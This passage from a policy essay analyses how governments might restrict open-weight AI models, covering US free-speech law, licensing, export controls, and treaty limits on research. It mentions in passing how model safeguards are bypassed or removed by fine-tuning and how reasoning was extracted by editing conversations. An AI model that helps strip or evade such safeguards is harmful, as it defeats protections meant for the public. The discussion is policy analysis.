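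The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code as such or only code with some further sign of expression. In September the Court told New Jersey to respond by October 26 (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). A single justice can prompt such an order, so it doesn't mean the Court will take the case. If the Court does, its answer will probably matter more for open-weight models than anything courts have said so far.

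### What the weights express or what they do

A court might uphold a ban on publishing a model even if the weights are speech. Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, posted the source code and object code of a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued under a copyright law that forbids distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that programmers communicate with one another through code, including object code, but it upheld the ban. The judges used intermediate scrutiny because the law applied to the program for its ability to unlock a disc, regardless of what programmers could learn from it.

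*Corley* is the most useful precedent for a government that wants to restrict weights, because it would let a judge rule without deciding whether weights are speech. In Lawfare, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein apply the same reasoning to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model couldn't reasonably be expected to help cause mass casualties or to take precautions that are probably impossible with an open release. They argue that such a rule restricts weights because of what they do. They compare it to a ban on fires in a dry summer, which is lawful even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. They concede that a rule against AI criticizing the government would be unconstitutional, as would a safety standard that officials had deliberately made impossible to meet.

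The weak point in this argument is that a language model mostly produces text. One can tell whether DVD software has unlocked a disc without reading anything, but testers who fail a model because it explains too well how to make a pathogen have judged the content of its answer. Mark and Scher admit that a court could well find such a test content-based and apply strict scrutiny. A test of hacking ability seems easier for the government to defend, because a tester can have the model attack a practice computer and see whether it breaks in.

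A ban on publishing a model might also survive strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to terrorist groups. Congress thought that even harmless-looking help would free up resources for violence, and the Court didn't demand proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think the case would help a government worried about biological weapons, though some judges may find loss of control over AI too abstract. But *Holder* was about people working with particular terrorist groups, and the Court stressed that independent advocacy remained legal. A developer who posts a model publicly isn't working with any particular group, so the precedent may not apply.

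The level of scrutiny also affects how imprecise a rule can be. MIRI's draft treaty uses a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is easy to check but would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A court might accept those errors under intermediate scrutiny, because the government needn't choose the least restrictive rule. Under strict scrutiny, a publisher would present examples of both errors and ask why companies may still sell access to closed models with the same abilities. The government would need to show what harm the release adds, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox would be good evidence.

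Courts have not settled which level of scrutiny applies to AI laws in general. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a description of their training data. The level of scrutiny is now at issue in the Ninth Circuit, according to the legal research group LawAI.

### TikTok and Chinese models

The Supreme Court's closest decision on banning a piece of software is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The justices unanimously upheld the law. They assumed, without deciding, that it burdened speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny because the law was justified by the risk that China might use the app to collect sensitive data on about 170 million Americans, which had nothing to do with the content of the videos. The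 Court deferred to the government's prediction about this risk, even though China might not have collected the data yet.

In July 2026 people in Washington were using nearly the same arguments against Chinese open-weight models as they had against TikTok, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). Those arguments don't transfer well. Moonshot's Kimi model sends no data to China when it runs on somebody's own offline computer, so stopping data collection could justify a rule against using Moonshot's online service, but hardly a rule against the weights. The government could say that Chinese models spread propaganda, but then it would be objecting to their content. TikTok could also stay open under a new owner, whereas a ban on weights would leave no lawful way to get them.

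The Court's deference in the TikTok case is the part that carries over to AI. The Court trusted a reasonable prediction about national security before the harm had occurred, and any government restricting AI will also rely on predictions. The justices stressed, however, that their ruling was narrow and depended on TikTok's scale and its foreign owner's access to data.

### Forbidding publication in advance

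Punishing a developer after release does little good, because nobody can take the weights back. A government would therefore want to act before publication, but US courts dislike prior restraints, which forbid speech before it is published, more than any other kind of censorship.

A US court has allowed the government to block the publication of dangerous technical information. In 1979 a district judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The judge reasoned that freedom of speech can't require risking a disaster that would end it for everyone. The case never reached the Supreme Court, because a newspaper published a letter with much of the same information and the government dropped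 the case. *The Progressive* then printed its article.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this case. At least one judge was willing to block a publication because of an enormous danger, before anyone had built a bomb from it. But people had already seen what hydrogen bombs do, and Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. Scher works at MIRI, which wants to restrict AI research, and this makes the concession more credible. They expect a system of classified AI research to be a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage each time it enforced the system. It is very unlikely to meet that standard for a paper on training AI slightly more cheaply. An injunction may also be hard to maintain, since one letter to a newspaper was enough to defeat the one in 1979, when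 copying was much harder.

### What a licensing system would need

A licensing requirement is a prior restraint milder than an outright ban, since the publisher only has to ask the government first. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema owner was convicted of showing a film without submitting it to the state's censorship board. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the board could ban a film and leave the exhibitor to challenge the ban in court, with no guarantee of a prompt decision.

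Mark and Scher draw a list of safeguards from *Freedman* and related cases. The agency must have clear standards for approving or refusing an application and must decide promptly. The government must justify any refusal, and the applicant must be able to have a court review the decision. For AI models, these safeguards might require the agency to publish the pass mark for each test, decide within perhaps 30 days, and go to court if it wants to keep blocking the release.

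Licensing rules that don't depend on content are exempt from the full *Freedman* procedure. The Supreme Court held this in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large gatherings in parks, though it still required adequate standards and effective review by a court. A license to publish a model might qualify for the exemption if it depended on the model's hacking ability, but might not if it depended on the model's answers to questions about biology.

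The *Freedman* safeguards fit badly with the way most people imagine AI licensing. Mark and Scher model it on the regulation of drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants, where the company has to show that its product is safe. Under *Freedman*, the government has to justify a refusal. Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, and it is often just as hard to prove that one is dangerous, so whoever has the burden of proof will tend to lose. One possible compromise is to make developers run the tests and hand over the results, while the agency has to persuade a judge that the results justify a refusal.

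Open models trail closed ones by months, so if a developer takes a year to win in court, its model will be obsolete by then. But a quick decision is risky, because a judge who wrongly allows a release can't reverse it later.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. This seems sensible, because if the government added them only after a court had struck down the system, anyone could publish any model in the meantime. Procedural protections guard developers against slow or arbitrary officials, but they can't save a law that restricts too much speech for too weak a reason. And if weights turn out not to be speech, the government will have made its own job harder unnecessarily.

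If the present American review system became compulsory for open models, its lack of clear standards would be a weakness. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the Trump administration hadn't published its review framework by October 2026 or made clear which models it covers. The program was voluntary and apparently excluded open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, so their publishers had few grounds to sue.

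Even a perfectly drafted license can be imposed only by someone with the authority to do so. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, and they worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. A president who relied on a strained reading of an old statute would take a considerable risk. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models.

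### The same model under three laws

Suppose an American startup wants to post a model with a trillion parameters. Training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and tests show that the model can break into ordinary office networks.

| Law | If weights aren't speech | If weights are speech |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may publish a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP | Very likely valid | In serious doubt |
| Nobody may publish such a model without passing a hacking test | Very likely valid, if Congress authorized it | Probably valid, with the safeguards |
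| Nobody may use a model to break into computers | Valid | Valid |

The ban on release looks neutral because it depends on a count of operations, not on opinions. The government would cite *Corley* and ask for intermediate scrutiny. The startup would answer that the law also bans models that can't hack anything, and that no test result could get a model released. A law that only punished publication afterwards wouldn't be a prior restraint in the strict sense. But the government would want to stop the file before it spread, so it would ask a judge for an order against the startup. It would then have to prove the kind of damage it failed to prove in the Pentagon Papers case.

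Under a licensing requirement, the argument would be about this particular model. The agency could show the judge how the model broke into a test network, and the startup could dispute the test or offer to remove the ability. Given these results, the startup would probably lose. If the agency had refused the license because the model gave detailed answers about viruses, the case would be closer, since the judge might apply strict scrutiny.

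A law against harmful use raises hardly any First Amendment problem, and breaking into computers is already a crime. Paradis also thinks that rules on hazardous uses and capabilities are easier to defend than rules on the models themselves. Under a law against harmful use, the startup could publish its model freely, but the police would have to find the intruder after the break-in, and the intruder may live in another country. Lawmakers can also lose this legal advantage by banning a tool when they meant to ban an act. Minnesota passed a law in 2026 against technology that makes fake nude pictures of people, and xAI sued in July to block it. In *strict scrutiny*, by Masnick and Gellis, Mike Masnick calls such apps bad and wants people to shun them, but still thinks the law is far too broad and pretty clearly unconstitutional.

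The law that is easiest to defend in court does the least to stop the model from spreading. A license tied to a specific, measurable danger looks like the best compromise between controlling release and holding up there.

### Europe and international law

European judges would probably spend less time on whether weights are speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority", and the European Court of Human Rights reads this broadly. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), the Swiss authorities had refused to let a company use a dish to receive Soviet television from a satellite. The court held that Article 10 covers the means of sending and receiving information as well as the information itself, and a language model is arguably such a means.

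*Neij and Sunde Kolmisoppi v. Sweden* (2013), a case about file-sharing, comes closer still. A Swedish court had convicted two men who helped run The Pirate Bay, a website where people shared music and films, mostly without permission. The European court accepted that the men were helping people to impart and receive information, so their conviction needed a justification. It found that Sweden had sufficient justification because it was protecting the rights of copyright owners, and dismissed the complaint.

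Most of the argument in Europe is therefore about justification. A restriction must have a basis in law clear enough for people to follow, and it must serve a legitimate aim, such as national security or preventing crime. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it answers a pressing need and goes no further than that need requires. The court also applies this test when governments block websites. Governments get some leeway, especially on national security, and a license for dangerous models would probably have a better chance of being upheld than in the United States. A ban on all large open models would still be hard to defend if testing them would meet the same need.

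The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the same freedom in Article 11 and scientific research in Article 13. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers information "of all kinds", in any medium and across frontiers. It allows restrictions that are provided for by law and necessary for purposes such as national security, public order or other people's rights. The United States ratified the covenant but declared that people can't enforce it directly in American courts. China has signed but not ratified it. So the covenant would give a private person little help against an American-Chinese treaty banning open models.

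Article 10 doesn't rule out prior restraints, but the European court examines them with particular care, especially once the information is public. In the 1980s, British courts forbade newspapers to print extracts from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. In 1991 the European court accepted the ban for the period when the contents were still confidential. It held that the ban was no longer necessary once the book had gone on sale in the United States and people were bringing copies into Britain. A government that wanted to suppress a model already stored on thousands of drives would have to explain why its case was different. It could fairly reply that, unlike another copy of a secret everybody knows, each new copy of a dangerous model may do new harm.

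## Controlling release at the source

Training a leading open model costs more than $100 million, so few organizations can do it, and governments know who they are. Restricting what these organizations may publish requires no internet filter or house searches, so it is by far the cheapest control to run. But it has to work every time, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

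Suppose that over some years developers submit 20 models that really are too dangerous to publish, and that tests catch each one with a probability of 95 percent:

chance of at least one mistake = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

If the tests catch 99 percent, the chance falls to 18 percent. The formula treats the mistakes as independent, but testers who share a blind spot will tend to miss several models or none, which makes a first mistake less likely but probably worse.

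How much one mistaken release matters depends on the kind of danger the model poses. A model that can hack becomes less useful to criminals once defenders have used equally good models to fix their software. Defenders can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities in the same way, so a model that helps people make pathogens could stay dangerous for as long as copies exist. Copies do last, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* reports that thousands of models with their safeguards removed already circulate.

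### Who decides, and on what evidence

The US government considered most of the options in 2024. NTIA advised against restricting open weights immediately and proposed a procedure for deciding later. Officials would collect evidence on what open models can do and how far they trail closed ones, compare it with thresholds, and change the policy if the risks became significant enough. The restrictions NTIA discussed included staged release, in which the developer gives more people access as it learns about the risks, and government approval of a model's license before publication.

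| Rule | Who decides | Evidence | If it wrongly allows a release | If it wrongly prevents one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests | The developer | Whatever tests it agrees to | A developer in a hurry publishes a dangerous model | A cautious developer withholds a harmless one |
| Mandatory tests | The developer, after reporting the results | Tests that the government specifies | A developer publishes despite bad results | A small developer gives up because of the cost |
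| Capability threshold | Whoever sets the threshold | Scores on specified tests | Someone later adds an ability that the tests didn't find | The public loses a model no worse than those it already has |
| Staged or vetted access | The developer or officials, who choose the users | Users' identities and early experience | An approved user leaks the weights | Small companies and foreigners go without |
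| License | An agency, with review by a court | The developer's tests and the agency's own | The agency can't undo its approval | The model is obsolete before the agency changes its mind |
| Flat ban on new open weights | Lawmakers, once | Nothing about the particular model | A developer abroad publishes anyway | The public loses every harmless new model |

The rules can work together. A sensible license would include a mandatory test and a threshold, for example.

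Open models are harder to test than closed ones. The government can test a closed model as the service customers will use, including its filters, but for an open model it has to test what other people could turn the weights into. The developer would hand over the weights before publishing them. Testers would train away the refusals, fine-tune the model on hacking or biology, and connect it to good agent software before measuring what it can do. Removing the safeguards of a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, so testers who skip that step would underestimate what others could do with the model. Even a thorough test can become outdated, because next year's agent software may get more out of the same weights. A careful regulator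 would therefore set the threshold somewhat below the level of capability it fears.

The threshold for banning a release could be a specific ability, such as breaking into an ordinary office network without human help, or it could depend on how much a new model adds to what people can already download. The second approach avoids pointless bans, but it lets one reckless developer lower the standard for everybody. Once a Chinese company has published a model that can hack, an American company can truthfully say that publishing an equally good one adds very little.

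In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) look for policies between fully open and fully closed release. Staged access is the most natural candidate. A developer could first offer a model only as a service, let defenders use it to find and fix software flaws for six months, and then publish the weights. This is probably the best rule available for hacking risks, since a mistaken approval does less harm if defenders have had a head start. It helps much less with biological risks, because six months isn't long enough to prepare for a new pathogen. If a model fails a test for biological risk, the only useful response is to refuse its release.

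A flat ban has one real advantage: nobody needs to trust the tests. But without a lower limit, it would also cover a student's tiny translation model. Lawmakers would have to exempt models below some size or amount of training compute, and would again have to argue about where to set the threshold.

### Washington switches off two models

Before the summer of 2026, American policy relied mostly on developers to control their own releases. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The same month, the administration used a much blunter power against models already in use.

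On June 12, the Commerce Department informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier American use of export controls like this (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*).

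The government's evidence was a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) played down the finding. As the company understood it, the method consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. This had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a general way around its safeguards. Anthropic said that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no company could release a new model. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

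The government had lifted the controls by July 1, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring Fable gradually and could offer Mythos to American organizations, but most foreign partners had to wait for further talks with the government.

Anthropic had an interest in making the evidence look weak, and the letter gave no details. But if the company's account is roughly right, the order was a damaging mistake that lasted less than three weeks. The government could correct it because Anthropic still held the weights. Sending the same letter to the publisher of an open model would have achieved almost nothing. The order also applied a standard that no open model could meet, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards altogether.

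Anthropic and OpenAI at first chose for themselves who could use their most dangerous models, through programs for trusted partners. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. By mid-July the White House was telling both companies which organizations to admit, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). However, a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases.

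These restrictions also made open models more attractive to businesses that had lost Fable overnight, because nobody could take an open model away. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55 to 33 percent between January and June. Most of that fall must have come before the order, and price was a major cause. Still, restricting closed models but not open ones is likely to push some customers toward the models a government can control least.

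### Kimi K3 and the argument over Chinese models

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, U.S. officials began to discuss how to keep Americans from using it. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the options included limits on government purchases, security warnings, and the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would in effect have required Americans to get a license to use the listed companies' models. The Commerce Department had considered listing several Chinese AI companies the year before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of American models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported strong suspicions of large-scale distillation but no evidence that K3 had learned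 from Mythos.

The measures that Washington weighed would discourage people from using Moonshot's model, mostly by pressuring the companies that host it or build products on it. They would not control its release, because Moonshot is in Beijing and had already published the weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

The technology industry's open letter followed on July 24. Its signatories, including Microsoft and Nvidia, asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie any protections to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product a company can withdraw, but for open weights it means waiting until someone has used the model to do harm, by which time thousands of people may have a copy. The letter is more persuasive on distillation. The signatories point out that developers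 routinely train models on other models' outputs for legitimate reasons, and want the law to single out unlawful copying.

A few days later Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position, calling for mandatory safety tests, controls on exports of powerful chips, and action against industrial-scale distillation. His disagreement with the letter is partly about emphasis, since its signatories also want more testing. But Amodei praised only those open models that lack dangerous capabilities. If a capable open model fails the test and its developer can't add safeguards that survive fine-tuning, mandatory testing effectively bans it. Anthropic would gain from such a rule because its closed models compete with cheap open ones. That is a reason to examine the proposed tests closely, but it doesn't make them a bad idea.

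Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues against any ban on Chinese models, because bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares them to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised prices. The comparison supports the commercial argument but is much weaker on security, because an AI model could help its user hack a bank in a way that an electric car couldn't.

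On August 4 the White House showed the leading AI companies its framework for testing new models. Developers would voluntarily submit closed American models if benchmarks showed the most advanced hacking abilities, Xinhua reported. Companies could read "most advanced" differently from the government, and some feared that skipping the review would be risky. American open-weight models were exempt, as Hess (2026) also noted in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. For safety, the exemption is backwards, because it covers the only models whose release nobody can undo. A possible defense is that no American open model was then among the most dangerous, and Xinhua's sources expected that a breakthrough could bring open models into the review. Later that month the White House also left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security, as Stan (2026)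 noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

In September an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete hacking tools by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that one could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in hacking. The committee's own example shows a gap of five months, close to what other researchers had measured. The alarming change was that a model five months behind could now build complete hacking tools by itself.

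The committee also pointed to South Korea, where hackers broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, they used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is the kind of demonstrated harm that the industry letter had asked for, although establishing how much worse the model made the attack takes careful investigation.

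### Beijing's decision

The developers of the strongest open models are in China, so the Chinese government has more power over release than the American one. A US ban on publishing weights would remove Amazon's Ergo but leave Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. Scott Alexander argued in July on Astral Codex Ten that stopping American companies from offering Chinese models wouldn't be very effective, but a Chinese ban on producing them would be.

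Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China hasn't decided how much openness it wants. In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness, which many took as a promise that open-weight releases would continue. But Xi next said that AI must stay secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and so must have judged the risk of Kimi K3 and similar models acceptable.

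China benefits considerably from open models. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, help startups attract money and staff, and undercut American companies' prices. Since American export controls leave Chinese developers short of chips, it also helps that foreign users can run the models on their own hardware.

Webster considers two dangers that could change the government's mind. Dissidents might use open models to organize, but he doubts this worries officials much, because they already check identities and watch the platforms where people would have to organize. Hacking against Chinese targets is a more plausible reason for a crackdown. In July an American and British assessment still put the best Chinese models significantly behind at hacking, but Zhipu's September model made that finding less reassuring.

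In July Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, predicted in Hürriyet Daily News that China wouldn't want models as good as Mythos to be open either. So far this hasn't happened. Zhipu published a model roughly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and Moonshot published another leading model in November. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House committee. That might be a safety measure, or it might be a way to keep a commercial or military advantage.

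As of December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing has banned new open-weight models, but Beijing decides whether they are released, while Washington is mainly trying to compete with them and defend against them. The United States has no federal test that developers must pass before publishing weights. By mid-October it had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou, and was relying on purchasing bans and technical defenses. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation with Claude, which some had done to extract the model's reasoning. In November, the House committee recommended building American alternatives, finding out which models people are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying, and setting durable rules with allies.

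### Plan A's exchange of weights for methods

The AI Futures Project's Plan A contains the clearest proposal for a flat ban. It would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. New models would run in guarded data centers with internet connections so slow that stealing the weights would take decades, as Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten.

An ordinary ban would leave a few companies in control of the best AI. Plan A tries to prevent this by making companies publish their algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox that developers should "basically publish everything about how they train AI models". Any company with enough chips could then build a model as good as the leading company's. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the largest.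 If one government censored its companies' models, customers could switch to models from another country.

The publication rule is also meant to improve safety. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the plan, is subtitled "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that American and Chinese regulators would ban especially dangerous lines of research, and that outsiders could examine the evidence for each ban.

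Alexander likes the idea but doubts it would work as intended. A less idealistic government could ban open weights but drop the duty to publish, which would concentrate power in the way the plan is meant to prevent. Governments could also stop their citizens from using foreign models. This in principle requires a system like China's Great Firewall, but in practice the United States can threaten foreign companies until they block American customers. People could get around the block with a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from another country. Alexander remarks that only technically skilled people would manage this, the same people who can use open weights today.

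People might lose little from the ban if companies stop giving away expensive models anyway. Alexander expects governments to restrict open weights eventually, even without Plan A, and thinks fake pictures that schoolchildren make of their classmates are as likely to prompt this as hacking.

Published algorithms help a company that owns a data center, but unlike published weights, they don't let a person or a small hospital run a good model in private. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critic of the plan compares open weights to strong encryption. Few people need encryption on any given day, but everyone benefits from being able to switch to it, and if enough ordinary people use it, the government can't treat its use as a sign of guilt. Others reply that companies in different countries would compete to offer privacy, which may be true, but customers would have to trust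 those companies.

One of Plan A's authors conceded in that discussion that the plan "would still work OK without the open-weights ban". When another participant objected that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, the author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that better defenses could prevent the worst. So the plan's main protection against superintelligence doesn't depend on the ban, which is chiefly meant to prevent misuse. A government that thought it could defend its population against engineered diseases would have much less reason to adopt the ban.

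### Restricting research papers and code

MIRI's draft treaty takes the opposite approach to research. Article VIII would restrict research that materially advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The restricted topics are:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training superintelligence outside monitored data centers, or of evading the treaty's compute limits
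- better methods of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would sort this research into two classes, controlled and banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and prevent banned research. They couldn't fund, host, teach or publish banned research themselves. Work on specific applications, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs, would remain legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

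Scher and colleagues call such restrictions normally a bad idea. Their main reason for proposing them anyway is that better algorithms would defeat a limit on computing power. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, something that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^24, the treaty's limit for any training run, after a little over four years:

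10^26 ÷ 3^4.2 ≈ 10^24

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required computation about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress. A different kind of AI might need few chips from the start. If research continued, the government would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes. Scher and colleagues think that would be wrong even if it worked, and they see restricting a small number of researchers as a way to avoid monitoring everyone else.

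Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Six leading AI papers and announcements list 2,708 contributors between them. Allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

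The estimate is plausible for people who can improve today's largest models, since that work needs expensive experiments. It is much less reassuring about the discovery MIRI fears most, an efficient new method that runs on ordinary hardware. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers could pursue one with commonly available computers, and nobody can say in advance which of those millions they would be.

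To verify the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. Each country would also set up a secure way for people to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. Scher and colleagues would start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They are probably right that this would slow the field a great deal. But the penalties could be severe, and they suggest in a footnote exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence should count as a crime against humanity.

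The main precedent is nuclear secrecy under the Atomic Energy Act, which the government used against *The Progressive*. Officials routinely decide which nuclear information is secret, and Scher and colleagues want their international office to do the same for AI. They also cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose or even use their inventions. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography.

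Nuclear secrecy had advantages that AI secrecy would lack. Much of the knowledge came from a wartime government project, and anyone who learned it still needed uranium or plutonium to build a bomb. AI researchers have published their methods for decades, and people around the world already have the computers to try them. Cryptography is a closer but less encouraging comparison, because strong encryption spread despite American export rules.

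Scientists have sometimes agreed among themselves to restrict their research. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California adopted voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out specific experiments they considered especially dangerous, such as copying genes for toxins. It is harder to specify what people should stop doing in AI.

The transformer shows how hard it is to separate research on specific applications from research that advances general AI. Google researchers introduced it in a 2017 paper that tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. An official reviewing that paper under Article VIII would have seen a better translation program, the kind of specific application the treaty encourages. It became obvious only later that the design worked well for general use. Cheaper training raises a similar problem, because a method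 that halves the cost of training a medical model will often do the same for a general one.

The treaty's office could answer researchers' questions and revise the categories as it learned more. But rogue researchers could use a precise public list of forbidden ideas to choose what to work on, and a vague list would scare honest people away from lawful work. American courts would probably also treat a ban on publishing papers as prior censorship. The rule would be easiest to apply to work whose stated purpose is forbidden, such as a method for hiding a training run from inspectors.

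A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A wanted to limit advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and to make leaking it a serious crime. The commenter argued that most of the field's progress had come from openly shared discoveries, including the transformer, so preventing such sharing would slow it down. A Plan A author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims, but was open to stricter limits if there were enough political support and a way to reduce that harm.

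Another participant asked what would happen if researchers working under this secrecy found an extremely efficient method. The American and Chinese governments would both know it, and each could secretly run a superintelligence on a few hidden chips. The commenter replied that this would still be better than letting the whole world have the method, but put the probability of human extinction within three years at 95 percent even then. Even for its supporters, secrecy is mainly a way to delay the discovery and offers little protection once someone has made it.

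## Policing model hubs and cloud providers

If a developer publishes a banned model, perhaps from a country without a ban, a government can turn to the companies that store the file or rent out machines to run it. These companies are far fewer than users, and the big ones have lawyers and already remove illegal material. Their hardest job would be recognizing the model after thousands of people had copied and changed it.

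### How models reach their users

Most people get open models from a hub, where each model has a page with its weights, a settings file that describes its structure, and usually some instructions. The hub Hugging Face is run by an American company, and its main Chinese counterpart, ModelScope, belongs to Alibaba. Programmers share the code that goes with the models on GitHub. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio download a quantized model and run it on a home computer. Other people rent a machine from a cloud company and load their own copy, or pay a company like Fireworks to run the model for them.

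BitTorrent needs no host, because it splits a file into pieces and everybody who downloads a piece passes it on. A newcomer can join with a line of text short enough to paste into a chat. The file stays available as long as the people connected have all the pieces between them.

Hugging Face grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, according to its *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026). About half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most downloaded accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. From January to August 2026, 1.5 percent of the pages accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads, according to a company analysis reported in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

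A regulator would gain little by watching only the few hundred most popular model pages, because most downloads go to tiny models that nobody wants to ban. Friedman (2026), in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, examined the 3,000 most popular models in July. The most downloaded, at 255.4 million, was a small model that helps search engines compare sentences. Download counts are also a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) points out that a company can download a model once and run it on its own machines forever, while automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly.

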